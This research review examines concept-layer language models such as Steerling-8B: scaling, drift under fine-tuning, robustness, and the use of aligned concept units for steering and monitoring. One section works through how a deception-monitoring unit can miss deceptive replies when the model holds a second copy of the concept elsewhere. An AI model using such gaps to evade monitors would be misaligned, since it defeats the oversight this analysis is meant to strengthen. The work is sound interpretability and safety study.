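Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that researchers should treat concepts as a basic design choice, like the way a model splits text into tokens, instead of mostly looking for them in finished models. One reason is that only a fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random start. Madsen and colleagues also argue that equally accurate models can work differently inside, so an explanation found after training may describe only the model from that run. Fixing a list of concepts before training gives every run the same named concepts, though each run may still compute and use them differently.

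Shani classifies designs by where the concepts come from (the model's own representations or outside sources such as knowledge graphs) and when they enter (in the training objective, in the architecture, during text generation, or after training). Changing the objective is comparatively easy but leaves the architecture opaque. Changing the architecture lets people address and edit concepts directly but is more invasive. There is no shared benchmark for comparing these options. The two systems above, for example, were tested on different concepts with different measures.

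The position paper also raises objections to its own proposal. Somebody has to decide where one concept ends and another begins, and fixing the list of concepts too early may prevent the model from learning distinctions it otherwise would have. In Steerling-8B, the language model that wrote the tags largely determined the boundaries between concepts.

Explicit concepts also don't automatically combine the way human concepts do. Steerling-8B only adds them up. "The landlord sued the tenant" and "The tenant sued the landlord" could have identical scores for every known concept. The unknown concepts or the residual would then have to encode the difference in meaning.

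A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, criticizes the concept loss more directly, calling it an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. Its author worries that the model could come to look interpretable while its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is literally false of the last step, where changing a concept's score while holding the other parts fixed changes the output by a known amount. But the main network could still determine the output through computation that the named concepts don't describe, then produce scores that match the labels. Because the labels describe what a passage is about, scores can match them without showing why the model wrote it.

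## What happens to alignment with scale and further training

Most of the experiments so far measured alignment once, in a finished model of one size. Models in real use tend to be larger, and people often train them again on new data. Greater size or further training could weaken the match between a concept and its unit. The fullest evidence on both comes from Steerling-8B, whose concept layer Madsen and colleagues tracked across smaller versions of the model and through three stages of training.

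### Predicting an 8-billion-parameter model from smaller ones

They trained four families of language model. One predicted text from left to right, one filled in masked tokens as Steerling-8B does, and the other two added a concept layer to these designs. Each family had several sizes at each of four compute budgets. In the families with concept layers, they tracked four measures on held-out text:

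- Concept loss compares the concepts the model predicts for a passage with the annotator's labels.
- Separation loss, which the last section called the independence loss, measures how much the known and unknown parts vary together.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, with or without names, instead of the residual.
- Word match is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept's vector most promotes fit the concept's name.

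All four improved with compute in both families. For a measure that should fall, such as separation loss, the researchers fitted the curve

m(C) = e + A × C^(−β)

where C is the training compute, e is the limit that the measure approaches, and A and β determine how far it starts from that limit and how fast it gets there. For separation loss in the masked-token family, e came out at 0 and β at 0.217, so ten times the compute would multiply the loss by about 0.6. A second fit replaced compute with the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The table compares both predictions with Steerling-8B's results before instruction tuning.

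| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Separation loss | Lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Word match | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Steerling-8B's separation was better than the fit to compute predicted, a result Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but much worse than the second fit predicted. The second fit had explained more of the variation in separation among the small models (94 percent, against 75).

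In the second fit, concept loss and separation improved mainly with more parameters, while word match improved mainly with more training text. No single split of a compute budget between parameters and text is therefore best for all four measures.

### How far the fits can be trusted

Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. The small models with concept layers covered only a 30-fold range, from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as much as the largest small model, so the predictions extrapolate far beyond that range.

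The fits to compute explained only about half to three-quarters of the variation between models. Several of the fitted limits equaled the best possible value, such as 0 for separation loss and 1 for contribution. Madsen and colleagues take this to mean that the small models' curves had not bent enough to show where they would level off. The uncertainty interval for the limit of separation loss ran from 0 to 3.7, and its upper end was well above the value Steerling-8B had already reached. Contribution approaches 1 in one fit but levels off at 0.864 in the other, which is slightly below Steerling-8B's actual score.

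The small models also used a different training recipe. They dropped the residual at random at a rate of 0.3 throughout, whereas Steerling-8B used a rate of 0.1 for its main run. Separation loss is especially sensitive to such settings. In the small models, the final phase of training reduced it by a factor of 3 to 10 by lowering the learning rate and making the model rely on its own concept predictions. A gap between prediction and result may therefore come from the recipe as much as from size.

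Every model had the same list of 33,732 named concepts. This makes models of different sizes easier to compare, but a larger model can draw finer distinctions, and the study does not test whether the concepts in a longer list would align as well. The fixed list also put the smallest models at a disadvantage, because the concept layer took up about 89 percent of their parameters, compared with 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

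Madsen and colleagues conclude that adding concepts shifts the relation between compute and text prediction by a small, fixed amount, so the harm to prediction does not grow with scale. But the models with concepts improved faster with compute partly because the smallest ones started so badly, and the researchers acknowledge that the measured trend is probably too steep. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 their best fit predicted. Nobody trained an 8-billion-parameter version without the concept layer, so only the small models can be compared directly with and without it.

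Contribution is also an imperfect measure, because it counts unnamed concepts together with named ones and adds absolute values, so terms that cancel still count. Suppose the named concepts add 3.5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 3.5, and the residual adds 1. The contribution is 7 out of 8, or 87.5 percent, which is almost exactly Steerling-8B's average. But the token's final score is 1, the same as it would be with the residual alone.

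### Three stages of one model

Over Steerling-8B's main training run, on 1.2 trillion tokens, contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but word match peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined. Separation loss stayed low for two-thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7.

Madsen and colleagues blame two settings that changed over the same period. The share of masked tokens was rising towards 80 percent, which left the model little context, and the output layer was receiving fewer true labels and more of the model's own concept predictions. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing the timing of the curves. They saw no such effect in trials with 1.5-billion-parameter models, but those trials used at most 30 billion tokens and could easily have missed a problem that appears only after hundreds of billions.

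The second stage, mid-training, made the changes to the concept layer described in the last section and returned to an even mix of masking levels. Instruction tuning then taught the model to answer requests.

| Measure | After main run | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Separation loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
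| Word match | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

In Madsen and colleagues' figures, separation loss rises by 85 percent after instruction tuning. They write that it "does decrease", but this is evidently a slip, since they also interpret the change as more overlap between known and unknown concepts. They suggest that the concepts in a reply may differ sharply from those in the request before it, whereas neighbouring passages of ordinary text tend to share concepts.

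Some of the rise in the loss could come from the two parts getting larger, because the formula squares their covariance without dividing by their variances. If both vectors became 17 percent longer at every token, the loss would rise by about 87 percent even if their correlation stayed the same. Larger concept terms would also be consistent with the higher contribution.

The concept losses stayed on in all three stages, except during four short phases of mid-training that taught the model to respond to steering and made up about 1 percent of that stage's tokens. Even in those phases, another loss trained the concept scores. The results therefore show what happens when a developer keeps supervising the concepts, but they don't show what happens in ordinary fine-tuning, where someone trains a finished model only on a new task.

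Removing the true labels from the output layer is a milder change, and its effect seems to depend on timing. In the small trials, word match stayed near 2.6 when the labels were phased out entirely early in training, compared with about 3.7 when half of them remained. Steerling-8B was trained with them until mid-training, by which time its concept vectors had formed, and its word match did not fall after they were removed. The concept loss was on in both cases.

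### The cost in benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, using seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned models. Only four tests appear in both sets, and the last column shows each model's average on those four.

| Model | Base, seven tests | Tuned, six tests | Shared tests, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 | 37.8, 38.7 |
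| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 | 27.4, 33.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 | 29.9, 44.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 | 45.8, 64.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 | 53.4, 64.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 | 57.5, 60.2 |

They estimate that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B. They also describe Steerling-8B as ahead of models with "comparable budgets", which can only mean LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek. Those two were therefore presumably at the low end of that range.

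Steerling-8B's score fell from 51.6 to 33.6 almost entirely because the tests changed. On the four shared tests, it gained about a point. The comparison with the other models is more worrying, because they gained between 3 and 19 points. Steerling-8B scored about 11 percent below the average of its peers as a base model and 26 percent below after tuning. Some of the other models' gains may come from a change in how their developers ran the tests. For instance, LLaDA's score on one set of science questions rose from 45.9 to 88.5.

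These results don't isolate how much the concept layer hurts performance, because Steerling-8B also had less compute, a different way of generating text from most of its peers, and a masking schedule that its developers regret. That schedule alone lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a quarter from its best, before mid-training reversed the drop.

### Why a unit may drift once its loss is gone

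A small calculation shows what the concept loss was holding in place. Let a concept unit's raw score be a = w · h, where h is the list of activations in the layer below and w is the unit's incoming weights. Let the output layer multiply a by a weight v. If both losses are cross-entropies, the gradient of the total loss with respect to a is

g = v(ŷ − y) + λ(ĉ − c)

Here ŷ and y are the predicted and true task labels, ĉ and c are the predicted and true concept values, and λ is the weight on the concept loss.

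Suppose the unit is "red", v is 1, and the model overestimates the chance that a red ball is a stop sign by 0.2. The task term is 0.2, so training lowers the unit's score. If λ is 4, the concept term cancels the task term when ĉ reaches 0.95, because 4 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.2, so the unit still classifies the ball as red. If λ is 0, nothing opposes the task term, and the score keeps falling until the model no longer overestimates that chance.

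The change also spreads to other inputs. With a learning rate of η, one step on input x′ changes w by −ηg h(x′), so the unit's score on a different input x changes by

−ηg h(x) · h(x′)

Fine-tuning on pictures with nothing red in them can therefore change how the unit responds to red objects, if pictures with and without red objects produce overlapping activations. If the model already handles the new task well, g is small and the unit barely changes.

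Freezing w and every layer below it keeps the unit's value the same for any given input, so the unit detects red on old data as well as before. Freezing w alone is not enough, because changes in the lower layers alter h. Even with all these layers frozen, training could still reduce v to zero in the output layer, and the unit would then detect red perfectly but have no causal effect. Continued supervision keeps the λ term in the gradient. It needs concept labels for the new data, or at least a record of what the old model predicted, and it prevents leakage no better than the original supervision did.

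A public adapter for Steerling-8B, trained on a single consumer graphics card, shows how easily someone can skip both precautions. *Steerling-8B Combined LoRA* adds a small set of trainable weights to the attention layers and trains them on 15,000 texts using only the masked-token loss. The concept layer's weights stay fixed, but its input activations can change. The developer describes the adapter as "fully preserving" interpretability, but the only metrics reported are loss and perplexity. A few sample texts do change when the developer turns a concept up or down, but the developer knew those concepts only by number, so the samples can't show whether the concepts still match their names.

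### Do concepts move in ordinary language models?

Two studies of models without concept layers give some idea of how much drift to expect. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) examined 19 checkpoints from the pretraining of two language models with about 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they found the directions that represented each of 12 concepts and measured how closely these matched the directions to which the ordinary loss was most sensitive.

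The match usually peaked when a probe's accuracy was rising fastest, or earlier. For some concepts it then stayed high or peaked again. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning a concept may need continual reinforcement. High sensitivity means that the ordinary loss was still acting on the directions that held the concept, though it doesn't prove that the concept moved.

*Capsule Lens* (2026) tracks concept directions during PPO, a reinforcement-learning method for fine-tuning language models. After 200 steps, the directions in one late layer had turned by 11 to 15 degrees from where they started (a cosine distance of 0.018 to 0.033).

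This is a small change for a researcher who can refit the directions, but it matters more for one who relies on a fixed unit. If a concept that lay exactly along one unit's axis turned by 15 degrees, that unit would keep 97 percent of the concept's length, and the other units would together hold a component 26 percent as long as the original. The unit would still detect the concept well, but setting it to zero would no longer remove the concept completely. Two hundred steps is also a short run, and neither study started with concepts that training had placed on chosen units.

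### Learning new tasks without losing old concepts

Researchers in continual learning study how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict concepts and then apply fixed logical rules to them, for instance to decide whether two objects have the same colour. They found that a model can have good accuracy on every task even though the meanings of its concepts have changed.

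In their illustration, the first task contains only grey and red objects, and the model learns both colours correctly. The second contains only green and blue objects. The model can label green objects "red" and blue objects "grey" and still answer every question in both tasks correctly. The error appears only if a later task pairs a red object with a green one, because the model would judge them to be the same colour.

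Marconato and colleagues proved that a model whose concepts satisfy the rules on every training example fits the task labels perfectly, even if those concepts don't have their intended meanings. Replaying old examples with only their final labels therefore doesn't rule out unintended meanings. To address this, they add a few examples with concept labels and penalise changes in the model's concept predictions on stored examples. This method outperformed other continual-learning methods on their three benchmarks.

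Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old*, tested a form of freezing. They divided photographs of birds and other animals into successive phases, each with new classes and new concepts, and gave the model only the current phase's data. Their method, CONCIL, trains the whole network in the first phase and then freezes the part that extracts features from the image. From then on it calculates the concept layer's weights directly:

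W = (Σ ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ (Σ ZᵀC)

Z holds the image features, C holds the concept labels, and λ here limits the size of the weights. Both sums run over all the phases so far, so the method can discard the old images and keep only a running summary. The resulting concept layer is the same as one fitted to all the data at once. The table gives accuracy in the second and ninth phases.

| Data and method | Concepts | Classes |
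|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary concept bottleneck | 73.6%, 65.0% | 61.2%, 15.1% |
| Birds, CONCIL | 82.3%, 82.0% | 62.9%, 60.4% |
| Animals, ordinary concept bottleneck | 92.6%, 74.9% | 76.0%, 17.9% |
| Animals, CONCIL | 97.1%, 97.0% | 87.4%, 85.5% |

The ordinary model's performance declined much less on concepts than on classes, perhaps because later phases repeat the same concepts but never the old classes. Lai and colleagues also scored forgetting separately. For the ordinary model's concepts, it averaged 0.28 on the animals and about zero on the birds, so the decline on birds may come from harder new concepts rather than forgotten old ones.

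CONCIL's frozen features keep it stable, but they can't adapt. If a new concept depends on a detail that the network didn't learn to extract in the first phase, no choice of W will recover it. The method also needs concept labels in every phase.

According to *Tree of Concepts* (2026), most work on continual learning in concept models concerns images or the addition of new classes. For patient records, the paper proposes defining each concept by a rule from a small decision tree, so that the definition stays the same when the rest of the model is updated. This works for tables of measurements, where a rule can refer directly to a recorded value, but not for a concept like sarcasm, which can't be defined by a threshold on a column.

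### The same weights on damaged images

A model may be given data unlike its training set even if it is never trained again. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three frozen concept bottlenecks built on CLIP, the pretrained image-and-text network, on photographs with noise, blur, fog or missing pixels. The table gives averages over ten kinds of damage at the harshest level, with the range across the three models.

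| Measure | 1,000 everyday classes | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 70–75% | 75–78% |
| Accuracy on damaged images | 27–35% | 16–29% |
| Images whose highest-scoring concept changed | 82–91% | 89–100% |

One model's concept values are all very close together, so the model divides each by its usual spread before passing it on. For a photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's value by only 0.00008. The usual spread was 0.00003, so the rescaled value dropped from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model's prediction changed to egret. A monitor tracking the total size or evenness of the concept values would have shown almost no change.

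Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the concept layer, because CLIP's own representation kept an average cosine similarity of 0.72 or 0.73 with the clean version. But that similarity corresponds to an angle of more than 40 degrees, so the concept layer was receiving quite different input. Severe damage to the input can also hide a feature altogether, and the feature should then score lower.

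Some concepts were much more stable than others. When the researchers removed the least stable ones and retrained the output layer on clean images, accuracy on moderately damaged images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points for everyday classes and by 1.8 to 9.5 points for birds. Removing the same number of concepts at random never improved accuracy.

### Different seeds and different lists

The share of a sparse autoencoder's features that reappear when it is retrained with a new random seed varies widely. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93 percent of features matched between runs of a sparse autoencoder with 15 features, compared with about 30 percent for large ones. In *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025), five autoencoders, each with 4,096 features, agreed almost perfectly on the most heavily used concepts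 but differed widely on rare ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that, across ten runs per setting on synthetic data, the seed could substantially affect how well even the best single feature matched a known concept.

Supervised units avoid part of this problem, since the labels determine which unit stands for "red" in every run. If a language model writes the list of concepts, though, the list can vary between runs. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tested this by having GPT-3 generate the list for an image classifier a second time. The new list had 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 71.89 percent instead of 71.95, but the concepts behind a given decision, and their weights, could be quite different.

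Even with a fixed list of concepts, two training runs may use the same concepts differently. Madsen and colleagues trained the full model, Steerling-8B, only once, which took about three weeks on 320 GPUs. Nobody knows whether "contract law" would raise the score of "court" by a similar amount after a second training run.

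## Whether aligned concepts help monitoring and control

People can monitor a model by reading an aligned unit's value, which suggests whether a concept, such as fraud, is present in what the model is processing. They can also control the model by raising or lowering that value to change the output. The two uses rely on different tests, so a unit can be good for one and useless for the other.

| Use | Tests the unit has to pass | What goes wrong otherwise |
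|---|---|---|
| Trusting a high reading | Detection, purity | Something other than the concept raised the unit |
| Trusting a low reading | Detection, completeness | The model uses the concept through other units while this one stays low |
| Adding the concept | Causal effect, purity | The output stays the same, or changes in unwanted ways too |
| Removing the concept | Causal effect, purity, completeness | The model keeps using another copy |

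A unit could monitor a concept accurately even if it sat on a side branch with no connection to the output. For control, the unit has to affect the output, but it doesn't have to be a good detector. Someone who wants a model to write about tennis needs a unit that produces tennis text when they raise it, even if it rarely rises on its own. Correcting a concept in a classifier combines the two uses, because a person has to notice a wrong value before replacing it.

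### What a low reading rules out

Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies, 100 of them deceptive, and someone monitors a "deception" unit. The unit's activation is high for 90 of the deceptive replies, so its missed-detection rate is 10 percent. It is also high for 1 percent of the honest replies, which produces 99 false alarms. The other 9,811 replies have low readings, and 10 of them are deceptive.

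Suppose the model also represents deception in other units, and 40 of the 100 deceptive replies depend only on those units. The monitored unit stays low for all 40, so the monitor misses them, along with 10 percent of the other 60, for a total of 46.

| | One copy of the concept | A second copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies missed | 10% | 46% |
| Chance of deception after a low reading | 1 in 981 | 1 in 214 |
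| Share of alarms that are correct | 48% | 35% |

Without a monitor, the chance that a reply is deceptive is 1 in 100. After a low reading, deception is about a tenth as likely in the first case but still about half as likely in the second.

Testing the unit alone may not show which case applies. If the test examples all resemble the 60 replies that go through the unit, the researchers will measure a missed-detection rate of 10 percent in both cases. To check whether the unit captures everything the model represents about deception, they have to examine the other units, for instance by training a classifier to predict deception from them. In Steerling-8B, a second copy of the concept could be among the unnamed concepts or in the residual, and the losses that discourage this penalize only linear dependence.

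### Adding a concept to Steerling-8B's text

Madsen and colleagues ran the most detailed control experiments on a model with a concept layer. They add a concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers, so the later layers can build a sentence around the concept. Raising the concept's score in the concept layer would be simpler and would change the final token scores in an exactly predictable way, but it would add the same amounts to the same tokens' scores at every position, regardless of context.

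Let K_c be the vector for concept c, and let e_c be the same vector scaled to length 1. At every masked position, and in every layer from a chosen one onwards, they compute

h ← h + γe_c

The strength γ has to vary between concepts because some directions affect the output more than others. It equals a fixed target τ divided by the largest dot product of e_c with any token's output weights. The "contract law" vector from the earlier example, (2, 1), becomes (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. If "court", with weights (1, 0.5), is the token it raises most, the largest dot product is 1.12, and a target of 5 gives γ = 4.5. A concept whose largest dot product is 0.5 would need γ = 10. This calibration covers only one addition, but the method repeats the addition in each later layer, so the total effect is harder to predict.

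To test this, Madsen and colleagues picked 72 concepts at random and had the model write 128 tokens from a fixed prompt. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the concept was present and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. For comparison, they put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead.

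| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the main run | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short trial, no steering losses | Steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short trial, with steering losses | Steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| After full mid-training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

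After the main run, steering made the concept more obvious than prompting did but produced worse text, so prompting had the better combined score. Much of the quality gap arose because prompting improved the text, perhaps by giving the model a subject. Steering reduced quality by only 0.14 points compared with text written without intervention.

More seriously, about a third of the concepts never activated. When the researchers added these concepts' own directions, the concepts' scores in the concept layer stayed near zero at every strength. The main run had not required the weights that detect a concept to match the vector that writes it.

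### Training the model to respond

Madsen and colleagues' diagnosis was that the model had never met an injected concept during training, so it had no way to respond to one. Their remedy was the steering phases early in mid-training, which injected concepts and added two losses at the injected positions:

- The respond loss is −log k, where k is the injected concept's score. A score of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.1.
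- The express loss is −log p, where p is the total probability the model assigns to words typical of the concept. These are the words that occur much more often in passages with the concept's label than in the corpus as a whole.

The respond loss trains the model to detect the injected direction, and the express loss trains the direction's effect on the output. A high score alone wouldn't be enough, because the direction might mostly promote filler words.

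The fairest test of these losses is a pair of short trials that started from the same checkpoint and each trained on 10 billion tokens of the same mixture. Only one included the steering phases. The combined score was 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them. Most of the gain was in quality, which rose by 0.15, while the concept score rose by only 0.04. Results on five ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The trial without steering losses also improved on the original score of 1.020, so other parts of mid-training helped too.

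The final model scored 1.148, lower than the better trial. The steering phases came at the start, and almost 150 billion tokens of ordinary training followed them, compared with fewer than 10 billion in the trial, so the model may have partly lost what it had learned. The two runs also used different mixtures of text, which could also explain the lower score.

The published figures don't show whether steering the final model works as well as prompting it. Steering scored 1.148 and prompting scored 1.156, but Madsen and colleagues measured prompting only on the earlier checkpoint. Mid-training then raised the model's average benchmark score by about 10 percentage points, and it may have improved the prompting score too.

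The combined score also hides some failures. If one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is the combined score, although neither text is useful. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the final model scored 0.963, up from 0.843 after the main run. They don't give this figure for prompting. The improved averages also don't show how many of the unresponsive concepts began to respond.

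The judge, Mistral Small 3.1, had also tagged the original passages and named the concepts. Its judgments may therefore reflect the same criteria for what counts as "contract law", including any mistakes.

An earlier test gave a different balance between concept and quality scores. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered Steerling-8B towards 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The average score was 0.783 for concept and 1.371 for quality, and the combined score was 0.997. Quality was 84 percent of the level for unsteered text, but the concept was often weak or missing. The test had no prompting baseline.

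### Suppressing a concept

Subtracting a concept's direction can promote unrelated words. If the direction for "publishing" has a dot product of 2 with the weights for "journal" and −1.5 with those for "problem", subtracting it once lowers the score for "journal" by 2 but raises the score for "problem" by 1.5. Madsen and colleagues saw this with a real publishing concept, where plain subtraction promoted words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Deleting red in the colour autoencoder destroyed cyan for a similar reason.

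Their solution is to subtract only the positive part:

score(y) ← score(y) − s × ReLU(e_c · W_y)

Here, s is the strength and W_y holds the output weights for token y. "Journal" still falls by 2s, and "problem" does not change. They combine this with a negative injection in the earlier layers.

The formula makes words associated with the concept less likely, which may be enough to keep a subject out of a reply. But the model could still use the concept to decide what to write, then express the result in other words. Nguyen describes a more direct method, which sets the concept's score to zero in the concept layer. This removes the named concept's term exactly but leaves any copy of the concept in the unnamed concepts or the residual.

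### Steering models that have no concept layer

Researchers routinely steer other models without prompts, and Madsen and colleagues cite several methods for doing so, although they write that it "is not possible in other existing models". For steering, the value of training a concept layer depends on whether it works better than these post-hoc methods.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods on two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, a language model helped to produce 144 training examples, half of which contained it. One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, computes

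w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

If h is an activation vector and w is a concept's direction, the dot product h · w serves as a detector for the concept, and adding a multiple of w to h steers the model. A linear probe's direction can also be used for both detection and steering.

The detection test included difficult negatives, which were texts that used a related word in another sense. A negative for the concept "bridges" might be about the card game. In the steering test, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while a method added the concept. A language model scored each reply for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose each method's steering strength and the other half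 to test it.

Prompting was the best steering method, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means and similar methods were best at detection, and sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. It was competitive on both tasks without changing the model's weights, so a direction can be trained to do both without a concept layer.

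The result for sparse autoencoders depended partly on how researchers chose the features. AxBench took its concepts from the existing labels of published autoencoders, so a feature with a poor label could fail even if it controlled something else well. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead used supervision to select and label the features. On the same benchmark, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that labels help steering even when researchers add them after training.

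Steerling-8B's scores aren't comparable with AxBench results. Madsen and colleagues based their test on AxBench but left out its instruction-following score, and their headline figure combines average scores rather than the scores of individual replies.

### Separate coordinates after training

Post-hoc directions often overlap, so steering one trait can change another. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, address this by giving each direction its own coordinate in a finished model. They place the steering directions u₁ to u_k in the first k columns of a matrix U, fill the remaining columns to complete a basis, and compute

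z = U⁻¹x

In the new coordinates, u₁ is (1, 0, 0, …), u₂ is (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. A researcher changes one entry of z and multiplies by U to get back to the model's own units. This change of basis is a rotation only if the original directions were at right angles.

For example, suppose the direction for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) is (1, 0) and the direction for warmth is (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.8, 0.6) is the sum of the two, so its coordinates in the basis formed by these directions are (1, 1). Its dot product with each direction is 1.8.

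The usual way to remove sycophancy is to subtract the activation's component along the sycophancy direction. This leaves (0, 0.6) and reduces the dot product with warmth from 1.8 to 0.36. If we instead set the first new coordinate to zero, the activation becomes (0.8, 0.6) and the warmth coordinate is still 1. But the activation's dot product with the sycophancy direction is 0.8, so a detector that uses this direction would still detect some sycophancy. The two traits are independent in the new coordinates by definition, and only an experiment can show whether they also separate in the model's behaviour.

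Ogasawara and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat by reducing sycophancy while increasing warmth. Scores are percentages, and a higher score means more of the trait.

| Intervention | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Reduce sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Change both, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Change both, addition in new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Change both, setting new coordinates to target values | 51.5 | 43.0 |

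The new coordinates preserved more warmth for the same reduction in sycophancy, but warmth still fell well below its original level. Ogasawara and colleagues think warmth and sycophancy are partly inseparable. The improvement from addition is harder to explain than the improvement from setting values, because adding a fixed amount to a new coordinate and converting back is the same as adding that amount of the original direction. The gain presumably comes from adding different amounts.

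They also found that steering works only within a limited range, which differs between traits. For a trait related to seeking power, the effect levelled off below a strength of about −0.6 and reversed above 0.5. They therefore rescaled the steering strength for each trait so that −1 and 1 mark the ends of its useful range.

### What alignment during training adds

A concept layer assigns tens of thousands of concepts to known positions in the model from the start, whereas post-hoc methods have to find each concept's direction. This is useful for monitoring many concepts at once, but it requires labelling the training text.

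Training can also change where the model stores a concept. The adversarial loss in Sun and colleagues' models pushed concept information out of the unlabelled units and made steering much more effective. Gradient routing made it possible to remove most of a model's knowledge of a subject by deleting the weights reserved for it. A direction found after training leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't produce either result by itself.

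The benefit of aligned concepts for steering a large language model remains unproven. Madsen and colleagues compared their method with prompting and with no intervention, but not with difference-in-means. A direct test would use the same labelled examples to fit a post-hoc direction in Steerling-8B, then compare it with the concept's own vector. A stronger test would also repeat the post-hoc method in a model of the same size without a concept layer.

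Post-hoc methods may also need fewer labels than the comparison suggests. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describe each activation by its similarity to the activations for 300 fixed prompts. These similarities form a shared coordinate system for models with different internal dimensions. They found directions for ten properties in some models, averaged them in the shared system, and converted the averages into directions for another model that had contributed no labelled examples.

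With each model held out in turn, detection had an average AUC of 0.95 across the ten properties for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models. The converted directions also raised a model's refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points. The method worked less well on Gemma, whose directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with those of the other four, compared with 0.79 among the four. A shared list of concepts can therefore be useful across some separately trained models, even if nobody planned for it during training.

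### Toxicity, harmful requests and deception

Few direct tests of aligned units involve concepts that matter for safety. Sun and colleagues tested a chatbot with separate units for detecting harmful questions and for controlling whether the answer is toxic. There appears to be no comparable test for deception by the model itself.

The largest reported effect for Steerling-8B comes from its developer, Guide Labs. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a test on prompts about subjects such as weapons, self-harm and manipulation, taken from the safety dataset WildGuard. The base model gave harmful answers to 80 percent of them. The rate fell to 29 percent when Guide Labs suppressed concepts that were active in the harmful answers and copied in the pattern of concept scores from the reply "I cannot help with that."

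This shows that the concept layer can strongly affect what the model writes, but the evidence for safety is limited. The post gives neither the number of prompts tested nor any results for harmless ones. A system that refused everything would have a harmful-answer rate of zero, so the rate of unnecessary refusals matters just as much. Copying in a refusal also requires a person or another system to recognise the harmful prompt first. Guide Labs says the method did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA, so the comparison is between different models as well as different methods.

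Steerling-8B's concept list is poorly suited to monitoring the model's own conduct. Only 8 of its 33,732 labels concern AI safety. A language model assigned the labels by judging which categories were relevant to a passage, so they identify the subject of a text. A "deception" unit trained this way might activate strongly on a detective novel and weakly on a confident lie about a bank balance. To label deception by the model, researchers would need examples in which they knew the model had the correct information but gave a false answer.

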